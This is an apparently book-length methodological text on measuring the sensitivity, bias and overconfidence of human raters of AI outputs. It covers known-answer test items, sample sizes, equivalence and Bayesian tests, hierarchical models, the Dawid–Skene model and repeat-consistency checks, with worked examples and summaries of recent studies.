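*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had earlier tested whether an assertive tone affects how people judge facts. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers themselves also labelled 300 examples for each kind of error.

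Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious outputs. In a separate group's ratings, outputs that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (correlation 0.68). That correlation alone does not show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

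Hosking and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to spot errors in assertive text, but their main comparison uses only the total number of errors reported, so it cannot show this. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are flawed and a rater flags 20. She may have found 20 real errors, or she may have flagged 6 flawed outputs and 14 sound ones, which is 20% of each kind and a d′ of zero. The same shortfall could therefore come from a cautious threshold or a complete lack of sensitivity. The results are better evidence of a shared bias, since the effect of tone remained after they combined the labels of several crowdworkers.

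Such a bias could arise if people form an overall opinion of a response first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error, as Hosking and colleagues suspect. When they showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for different prompts, the crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. If the suspicion is correct, raters' answers to ten separate questions about an output may all reflect the same general impression.

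In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks, the evaluators relied more and more on surface features and accepted flawed but well-formed answers. The tasks and rating forms changed from round to round, so it is hard to say whether harder material, fatigue or the new forms caused the decline. It is also unclear whether the evaluators became less sensitive or just more lenient.

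### Noticing a behaviour and liking the answer

A newer study with a current model, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), separates threshold from sensitivity more clearly. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to people who had posted on Reddit to vent or ask for advice. It replied with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's view of events or of who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it may also reinforce a distressing misreading of what happened.

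Ninety-four members of the public rated a sample of the replies, with about three raters per reply. The researchers compared the raters' majority verdict with that of two clinically trained annotators, using only cases where the annotators agreed. The signal here is the behaviour, so a hit means noticing it. The values of d′ and c below follow from the published rates.

| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
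|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.41 |

d′ is almost the same for all three behaviours, so the raters could tell endorsement from its absence about as well as they could for soothing. They missed 12 of the 30 clear cases of endorsement, described in the paper as a blind spot, because they needed more evidence before reporting it. Giving them examples of what counts as endorsement, or telling them to report it when in doubt, might therefore recover many of the misses but also produce more false alarms.

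With only 30 positive cases, the standard error of d′ for endorsement is at least 0.23, so there could be a real difference in sensitivity. The reference labels are also uncertain, because the two trained annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa of 0.40). Keeping only the cases on which they agreed probably made the task easier. Members of the public also disagreed with one another far more than you would guess from the majority figures.

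The same raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. But in the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the version with no role, while the therapist did the opposite. A developer choosing between them by helpfulness scores would have little reason to notice this difference.

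A rater can honestly answer "Is this helpful?" without providing any information about "Does this endorse the person's view?", so the result reflects neither a threshold problem nor a lack of sensitivity. The differences between the versions were also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation from the version with no role, and the researchers did not test whether any version left people better or worse off. The study therefore shows that user ratings can miss a behaviour that clinicians may care about, but not that users preferred harmful replies.

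### Who the rater thinks wrote it

Beliefs about where a text came from may also affect judgements. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, asked 230 people to read answers to dilemmas and everyday choices. About half of the answers came from people and the rest from older GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed who had written each answer and said whether they agreed with its decision and reasoning.

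Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. When the researchers sorted the answers by true author instead, they found that participants agreed more with human answers on everyday choices but more with AI answers on the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others.

The researchers interpret the first result as a bias against AI. However, participants formed their own beliefs about authorship, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who dislikes an argument may conclude that a machine wrote it. Rae (2024) avoided this problem in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* by assigning the source. Rae showed people human-written news, travel and health texts and jokes, and told them that a person, a person with AI help or an AI had written each one. The supposed author made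 no difference to how people judged the content, though they thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved.

Neither result shows whether people's beliefs about the source affect their sensitivity. The moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so Garcia and colleagues could measure only which way people leaned. Rae's summary of the findings covers overall judgements of content, not whether people could tell good texts from bad ones.

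Distrust of AI has a limited effect on most raters of AI outputs. If they know that an AI wrote everything in front of them, it will shift their threshold for the whole batch but won't change their d′. It can distort a comparison when a batch mixes human and AI work and raters have to guess which is which. Those guesses may have little to do with the real source. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels, whether they were reading rephrased passages, news summaries or persuasive writing.

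## Testing raters on items with known answers

A manager can use known-answer items to find raters who are confident but no better than chance. The manager hides outputs known to be flawed or sound in the raters' ordinary work, records each verdict and the rater's confidence in it, and compares both with the correct answers.

### Building the test

The tester should start with real outputs that experts have checked, then copy each one and plant a single flaw in the copy, such as a changed figure or an invented citation. If raters approve or reject single outputs, half the raters get the flawed copy and half get the original. If they compare outputs, the tester pairs the flawed copy with a different good answer to the same prompt, because raters would spot the flaw if the two texts differed in only one line.

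Flawed and sound items should match in length and style. If planting flaws makes answers shorter, a rater who distrusts short answers will appear more sensitive to flaws than she is. Planting a flaw can also make a sentence awkward, so the sound copies need harmless edits of about the same size. To check the match, the tester can apply a crude rule, such as "flag the shorter answers", to the finished set. The rule's d′ should be close to zero.

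A test that scores raters only on the errors they catch rewards them for flagging too much. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71, but Litvak did not measure false positives, and a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have caught all 100. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, designed a work-sample test for people who use AI assistants. It avoids this problem by placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and passing candidates on a checking task only if they catch the errors and leave the correct content alone.

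To calculate d′, the tester has to divide false alarms by the number of sound items, so that the rate does not depend on how many other flags the reviewer raises. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines a reviewer's false-positive rate differently, as the share of its flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false positives from 12 to 9, but this rate rose from 9% to 13% because total flags fell from 131 to 69.

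### Placing raters on a grid

The tester works out each rater's d′, c and overconfidence with the formulas given earlier. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, chance accuracy is 50%, and raters fall into four groups:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy above chance** | Keep her on the task and tell her how well she is doing | Keep her on the task and check whether she is less sure when she is wrong |
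| **Accuracy at chance** | Train her or move her to work she can judge | Stop using her labels first, because they look reliable |

Nora and Omar, the two invented raters at chance, belong in the bottom row, Nora on the left and Omar on the right.

When raters judge single outputs, the tester should check d′ before placing anyone in the bottom row. A rater who flags 99% of flawed outputs and 90% of sound ones is right only 54.5% of the time, but her d′ is about 1.04, nearly the same as that of Rater A, who was right 70% of the time. She can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, but she needs to flag fewer outputs.

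### How many items a test needs

Suppose a rater's true accuracy on pairs is p. To have an 80% chance of showing that she beats 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about this many pairs:

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True accuracy on pairs | d′ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.18 | about 780 |

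When a rater's accuracy is half as far above chance, it takes roughly four times as many pairs to detect the difference. Testing her on single outputs takes even more items, because her accuracy is lower on them. A rater with a d′ of 0.36 judges 60% of pairs correctly but only 57% of single outputs, and it takes about 385 single outputs to show that she is better than chance.

These numbers are large for a hidden test. If one pair in ten is a test item, a rater has to judge 1,940 pairs to see 194 test items. At five minutes a pair, that is about four weeks of full-time work. Short tests can identify good raters, but they are poor at separating weak raters from those who are guessing.

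### A rater who gets 21 out of 40

Ruth compares 40 pairs with known answers and gets 21 right. Her accuracy is 52.5%, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 68%. Her mean confidence is 82%.

Ruth is clearly overconfident. Her confidence exceeds her measured accuracy by 29.5 points, and even if her true accuracy were 68%, the gap would be 14 points. But the test does not show that her accuracy is at chance, because she could easily be right 60% or 65% of the time. On a 40-pair test, a rater whose true accuracy is 60% will fail to score significantly above chance about four times in five.

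Psychologists have made this mistake in dozens of experiments. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments in which people learned a hidden pattern. In each experiment, the participants' awareness of the pattern was not significantly above chance, and the researchers concluded that they were unaware of it. The pooled results showed a small but clear degree of awareness (0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.22). The average experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness that small, which is similar to the chance that a 40-pair test will detect the ability of a rater who is right 60% of the time.

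### Showing that a rater is close to chance

Equivalence testing lets a tester show that any ability a rater has is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method of using two one-sided tests. The tester first chooses the smallest effect worth caring about. For example, a tester who decides that a rater with an accuracy below 60% is not worth employing might set the limits at 40% and 60%. One test must then reject an accuracy of 60% or more, and the other must reject an accuracy of 40% or less. The lower limit matters because a rater who is usually wrong is not guessing, and reversing her verdicts would make them useful.

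With both tests at the 5% level, a rater passes as "practically at chance" if her 90% interval lies entirely between the limits. Ruth's interval runs from 39.5% to 65.5%, so she does not pass. A rater who is guessing needs to judge about 215 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 860 if the limits are 45% and 55%.

No test can show that a rater's accuracy is exactly 50%, only that it falls within chosen limits around 50%. *Making 'null effects' informative* makes the same point about medical trials, where researchers can base the limits on what patients notice. For example, people with lower back pain report feeling slightly better after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. A manager could base her limits on the accuracy at which a label is worth its cost. She should choose them before seeing the scores, since limits chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any rater's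 score.

A Bayesian analysis compares how well two hypotheses predict the result. *The Importance of Proving the Null* (Gallistel, 2009) uses it to test whether people are performing at chance. The first hypothesis is that accuracy is exactly 50%. The second has to specify a range, such as 50% to 100% with every value equally likely. Ruth's score of 21 out of 40 is 3.9 times as probable under the first as under the second.

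Those odds favour chance mainly because the second hypothesis includes accuracies such as 90%, which Ruth's score makes very unlikely. If the range stops at 70%, the odds in favour of chance fall to 1.6 to 1, and if it stops at 60%, they fall to about 1.1 to 1. Gallistel therefore recommends calculating the odds for several upper limits. Ruth's score is good evidence that she is not an excellent rater, but it is almost no help in determining whether she is slightly better than chance.

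### The worst of many raters

Managers usually test many raters and look first at the lowest scores. Suppose 50 raters each judge 40 pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. There is about a 53% chance that at least one will get 21 or fewer right. That rater would look just like Ruth, despite being as accurate as the others, and would get 28 right on average if retested.

Raters with extreme scores tend to have had unusual luck, which they are unlikely to have again, so their later scores tend to be closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean. Psychonomic Society's *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The coin has about a 37% chance of showing five heads or fewer in ten flips, and an observer who keeps only the coins with such results will wrongly conclude that they are fair.

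Choosing the lowest scorers also exaggerates their overconfidence, because bad luck lowers their measured accuracy without lowering their confidence. If all 50 raters are 75% confident and their true accuracy is 70%, each is overconfident by 5 points, but one who gets 21 out of 40 will appear overconfident by 22.5. The manager should retest low scorers on new items and use only the second result to estimate their accuracy and overconfidence.

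A hierarchical model accounts for luck by estimating all the raters together. It treats each rater's ability as a draw from a population and estimates the population's average and spread from everyone's data. Psychologists use such models because one person's data are often too noisy to interpret alone, and people differ too much for a simple average to describe them (Rouder, Morey and Pratte, 2015). Items also differ, so the model should include a term for each item's difficulty.

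Suppose raters' true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model gives Ruth's own score about a third of the weight and the group average the rest. Her estimated accuracy is 64%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 72%. If raters varied more, her own score would get more weight. The method in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* estimates d′ and c in the same way, and can handle a rater with no false alarms without an arbitrary correction to the counts.

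The assumed shape of the population can change the conclusion. Suppose one rater in ten guesses on every item and the other nine are right 70% of the time. Ruth's score of 21 out of 40 then gives a 61% probability that she is a guesser. The first model could not have produced this result, because it assumed a single bell curve with very few raters near 50%. Veenman, Stefan and Haaf (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, stress the need to check how much results depend on such assumptions. The manager can look for a separate cluster of raters near 50%, though she will need many raters or long tests to see one.

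### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than those AI models produce on their own. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters caught 44% of the changed scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, a strong bias towards accepting the AI's scores.

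Their catch rate depended on how large the change was. If the false-alarm rate is 10% throughout, d′ varies as follows:

| Size of change | Changed scores caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |

Planting only the largest errors would have raised the experts' measured d′ from 1.13 to 1.41, and planting only the smallest would have lowered it to 0.73.

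They also excluded planted errors that the experts could only have recognised with knowledge from outside the video. One video contained an error of this kind that had not been planted. It placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. This error is not fully comparable to the planted ones, which were in the AI's scores rather than in the video. But excluding errors that require outside knowledge makes a test fairer to raters and less informative about the mistakes they will miss at work.

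Some types of flaw are also harder to catch than others. Every AI reviewer in Litvak's benchmark missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may find omissions hard to catch too, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Peh and colleagues plant the kinds of errors that studies have found in machine-written summaries, including omissions and unsupported additions. They insert the errors with code because the AI refused to state a falsehood when told to, and sometimes revealed the planted error by explaining its refusal.

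An alternative to planting flaws is to collect natural mistakes that got past a reviewer and were found later. These are realistic, but the collection leaves out mistakes nobody has found yet. A test that includes both planted and natural flaws, and reports d′ separately for each, shows whether the planted ones are too easy to detect.

### When the known answers are wrong

Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors as invalid. Clean items can also be invalid, because their checkers may have missed a flaw. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel examines each flag on a clean paper before counting it as false, and marks those it cannot settle as "ambiguous". Testers of human raters could similarly review any item that several good raters get "wrong".

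If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, a rater with true accuracy p will appear to have an accuracy of:

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a rater who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 58% of the time. The number of pairs needed to show that she beats chance then rises from 194 to about 304. A rater who guesses still scores 50%. Errors in a consistent direction do more harm. If the key is biased towards longer outputs, a rater who always picks the longer one gets credit for it.

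In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose using a reward model to choose test items. They select the pairs on which the model is most certain and suggest that experts review them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. This is an easy way to find clear cases, but a reward model trained on people's labels may share their biases. The pairs it finds clearest are probably also the easiest for raters, so a rater could get all of them right and still be guessing when two outputs are close in quality.

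### When raters recognise the test

A rater who recognises test items can answer those carefully and rush the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 people who chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks included an instruction to choose a particular answer, while for the other half they looked like ordinary pairs.

| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one |
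|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden checks separated the groups by 11 points and the obvious ones by 7. This fits the idea that hidden checks work better, but the evidence is weak. Each person's accuracy comes from only seven pairs, so the standard error of the four-point difference is at least 5 points. People who failed a hidden check were right on 81% of the other pairs, which suggests a lapse rather than guessing.

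In the mathematical model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, raters who are paid for passing respond to a longer and more accurate test by reducing their effort until they are just good enough to pass. Adding test items therefore improves monitoring much more slowly than would be expected from the usual statistics.

### One rater, many tasks

A rater's d′ depends on which kinds of flaw are tested, so a good test includes several. Peh and colleagues cite research on performance tests showing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. Suppose raters' average d′ across all kinds of flaw has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each rater's d′ also varies from one kind to another with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the test contains only one kind, such as invented citations, only half of the variation in scores reflects general ability, however many items the test has. With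 four kinds, the share rises to 80%.

If working conditions can change how the same person judges, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, spreading test items over several weeks will give a better estimate than presenting them all in a single session.

### When the rater uses AI

All these calculations assume that the verdicts are the rater's own. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September, reported that firms had dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do the work. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter. Another said that many people in a group of thousands had been caught, but the report gives no rate. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told 404 Media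 that its contracts forbid using AI to do the work and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

According to the documents, the people who check contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for patterns such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. These signs may help with written feedback, but when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers, speed may be the only clue.

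Known-answer items don't reliably catch raters who pass their work to an AI, because the AI may answer them correctly. When Peh and colleagues gave an AI the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A rater who guesses on half her pairs and passes the other half to an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 70%. Her d′ then reflects a mixture of guessing and the AI's judgement, and her score could change if she switched models.

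Whether this matters depends on what the employer wants to know. Peh and colleagues argue that employers should judge the joint work of person and AI, since that is what they receive. This makes sense when reviewers may use an assistant on the job, but less sense when a developer is paying for human preferences, especially if the assistant shares the weaknesses of the model under review.

Even where AI is allowed, it makes the person's contribution harder to measure. Peh and colleagues calculate that if an AI alone would pass an item half the time, a test needs about three times as many such items to measure the person equally well. In their design, candidates submit their work and then answer questions about it without the AI. They have tried the scoring only on simulated candidates so far, and they work for the institute that is developing the test commercially.

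A manager could adapt this by giving raters some known-answer items in a supervised session without AI, and comparing the results with those from known-answer items hidden in their ordinary work. A rater whose d′ is much lower under supervision may have been relying on AI, although nerves or an unfamiliar setting could also lower it.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden items with known answers could expose both habits. A rater who can tell the answers apart, but picks the worse one on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, will be right only about 25% of the time. Forty items are usually enough to show that such a score is below chance, which would indicate that the rater can see which answer is better and is choosing the other.

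## Estimating rater accuracy when the answers are unknown

Known-answer items are expensive to make, and some tasks have none. If several people rate the same outputs, an analyst can instead estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree. This requires certain assumptions about the raters' mistakes, and the analyst cannot confirm the most important one from the labels.

### Three raters and no answer key

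The rate at which two raters agree determines their accuracy only if they are equally accurate. With a third rater, their accuracies can differ. Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim judge the same outputs, half of which are flawed. Their errors are independent, and each is as accurate on flawed outputs as on sound ones.

Score each verdict +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A rater who is right with probability p has an average score of 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The analyst cannot see these scores, but she can see the product of any two raters' scores on an output, because it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. When errors are independent, the average product equals the product of the averages:

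(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1) = 2 × agreementᵢⱼ − 1

Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ida and Jon | 62% | 0.24 |
| Ida and Kim | 56% | 0.12 |
| Jon and Kim | 54% | 0.08 |

To find Ida's accuracy, p, the analyst multiplies the two values that involve her and divides by the third. The result, 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, is the square of 2p − 1, so 2p − 1 is 0.6 and Ida's accuracy is 80%. The same steps give 70% for Jon and 60% for Kim.

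Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) rules out such solutions by assuming that every rater does better than chance. It also shows how to calculate confidence intervals for the estimates, which can be wide. With 1,000 shared outputs, Ida's accuracy has a standard error of roughly 6.5 points, compared with 1.3 points on a known-answer test of the same length. The estimate is this imprecise because Jon and Kim make so many mistakes. If they were also right 80% of the time, Ida's standard error would be about 1.9 points.

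Raters in larger groups rarely all judge the same items. To handle this, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) assesses a rater by pairing up the other raters and repeating the three-rater calculation with each pair.

Joglekar and colleagues tested their intervals on real tasks in which people compared photographs of athletes, answered questions about images or graded other students' coursework. For the first two tasks, the intervals contained workers' measured error rates at least as often as they should have. For the coursework, the intervals were somewhat unreliable at confidence levels below 70%. The results are encouraging because workers' errors were not independent, as some items were harder than others. But for the image questions, the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct, so they could not have detected a mistake that most workers shared.

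### Raters who lean the same way

The simple equation also fails when raters share a response bias. If two colleagues approved everything, as Ana does, all three would agree on every output, and the equation would give each of them an accuracy of 100%.

Two raters can agree often just because both approve most outputs. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the product of their leans from 2 × agreement − 1, where a rater's lean is the share of outputs she approves minus the share she flags. For example, two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random agree 82% of the time, so 2 × agreement − 1 is 0.64. Each has a lean of 0.8, so the product of their leans is also 0.64, and the corrected value is zero, as it should be for raters who are guessing. This correction gives the right accuracies only if half the outputs are flawed. When that share is unknown, the analyst has to estimate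 it along with everything else.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patient records when the true answer for each patient is unknown.

Their model assumes that each item has a hidden true class, such as "flawed" or "sound", and that class t makes up a share πₜ of all items. Each rater j has a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. The entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that she answers k when the truth is t. Once the truth is fixed, the raters' answers are independent, so the probability of seeing a particular set of answers to item i is:

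P(answers to item i) = Σₜ πₜ × Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer, Π multiplies over the raters who judged the item, and Σ adds over the possible truths. The fitting procedure looks for the values of π and C that make the observed answers most probable:

1. Start by taking the majority's answer to each item as the truth.
2. Calculate each rater's confusion matrix and the share of each class as if those answers were correct.
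3. Use these figures to calculate the probability γᵢ(t) that the truth for item i is t. This is πₜ × Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the possible truths.
4. Recalculate the shares and the confusion matrices, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities. The new Cⱼ(t, k) is the sum of γᵢ(t) over the items that rater j labelled k, divided by the sum over all the items she judged.
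5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 is called the expectation step and step 4 the maximisation step, hence the name EM algorithm. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

Suppose we currently estimate that half the outputs are flawed and that Ida, Jon and Kim are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Ida flags an output that the other two approve. If it is flawed, the probability of those three verdicts is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it is sound, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The output therefore has a 53% chance of being flawed, so Ida's verdict narrowly outweighs the other two. In the next step, the output counts as 0.53 of a flawed output and 0.47 of a sound one.

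For a rater who either approves or flags each output, the confusion matrix contains her estimated hit rate and false-alarm rate, which the analyst can convert into d′ and c as usual. Three raters are the minimum, because their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: two rates for each rater and the share of flawed outputs.

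*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference labels, where the true label can be "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". One of its datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The paper defines a rater's reliability as her probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible truths. A rater whose labels were unrelated to the truth would score one third, however often she chose each label. The average reliability was 0.646. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

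The model also classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging of the labels. Training a language model on the re-estimated labels, with more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agreed, raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. This suggests that the estimates contain useful information, but it does not test any individual rater's score against known answers.

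### What a shared bias does to the estimates

Suppose three other raters cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. Instead, they approve long outputs and flag short ones 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Half the outputs are long, and length is unrelated to quality, so each rater is right half the time. Yet the three pairs of raters agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of outputs, the same rates as for Ida, Jon and Kim. The equations therefore give accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, which are actually the rates at which the raters follow length.

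If all three followed length 95% of the time, any two would agree on 90.5% of outputs, and all three would appear to be 95% accurate. If Ida replaced one of them, she would agree with each of the others only half the time, and the equations would put her accuracy at 50%, the same as guessing, even though she is the only one who can judge the outputs. Subtracting the raters' leans does not help, because each of them approves half the outputs. The Dawid–Skene model has the same problem, since its hidden classes can turn out to be "long" and "short" instead of "sound" and "flawed".

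*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) shows that agreement between two judges depends on how often they are wrong together as well as on how often each is wrong. If raters' errors aren't independent, three raters have three unknown accuracies and three unknown joint error rates, but only three agreement rates to estimate them from. Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because every new pair adds a joint error rate as well as an agreement rate.

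One extension of the model deals with errors that raters share because some items are hard. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the probability that rater m labels item i correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αₘβᵢ))

The rater's ability is α, and β measures how easy the item is. When β is zero, every rater guesses. A negative β describes a misleading item, on which better raters are wrong more often. However, an item whose answer is "sound" and whose β is positive leads to the same predicted labels as an item whose answer is "flawed" and which has a negative β of the same size. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the labels whether good raters judged an output correctly or were misled by it.

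Another difficulty is that quality often varies continuously. *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways of combining AI judges' ratings, points out that Dawid–Skene misdescribes such quality because it sorts items into a fixed set of classes. Several raters may then make the same mistake on an output because it is borderline.

### Repeated items, swapped order and identical pairs

Managers can also compare a rater with herself by showing her the same pair again after a delay, showing it with the answers in the opposite order, or showing her two copies of one answer. The table gives the results for four extreme raters who must always choose a winner, assuming the longer answer is better in half the pairs.

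| Rater | Same choice when the pair is repeated | Same answer chosen when the order is swapped | Choice between identical answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | Either | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | First | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | Either | 50% |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 100% | Either | 100% |

These checks expose the first two raters but cannot distinguish the third from the fourth. If the interface allows ties, identical pairs also show how often a rater reports a difference that does not exist.

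If a rater does not remember her earlier choices, how often she repeats them limits how accurate she can be. Applying the formula that converts two raters' agreement into accuracy to her repeat rate gives the highest accuracy she could have. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days, so their average accuracy was at most about 80%. A rater who repeats only half her choices must be guessing on every pair. The repeat rate does not set a minimum accuracy, because a rater can be perfectly consistent and always wrong.

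Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but if a rater makes the same choice 68% of the time, the standard error with 20 repeated pairs is about 10 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to notice someone whose choices are almost random, but not to rank ordinary raters.

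In their own data, some people rated identical or similar items very differently. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, someone gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded one. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. It is hard to generalise from three pairs, and only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

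Ghafouri and colleagues found, using a different measure of inconsistency, that removing inconsistent people flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and called a person inconsistent if her ratings within a theme varied a lot compared with her ratings of randomly chosen prompts. They then simulated panels of five drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half.

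People with high scores on this measure have not necessarily contradicted themselves. A careful rater's scores may vary within a theme because she finds one prompt about self-harm dangerous and another harmless. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict, but not that the excluded raters were wrong.

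Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss raters who misread the question the same way each time. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer wanted to know whether the answers were comforting. Interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria may reveal such misreadings.

### Differences in how raters use a scale

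Some recent methods correct for raters who use the same scale differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrow one from educational testing, where examiners differ in how harshly they mark essays. Their item-response model predicts which of two neighbouring grades, k − 1 or k, an output will receive:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

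In this equation, θ is the output's quality, δ is how demanding the criterion is, and ρ is the rater's severity, a form of response bias for graded ratings. Each rater has their own threshold τₖ, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary 5 or 6, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose 6 over 5 only 27% of the time.

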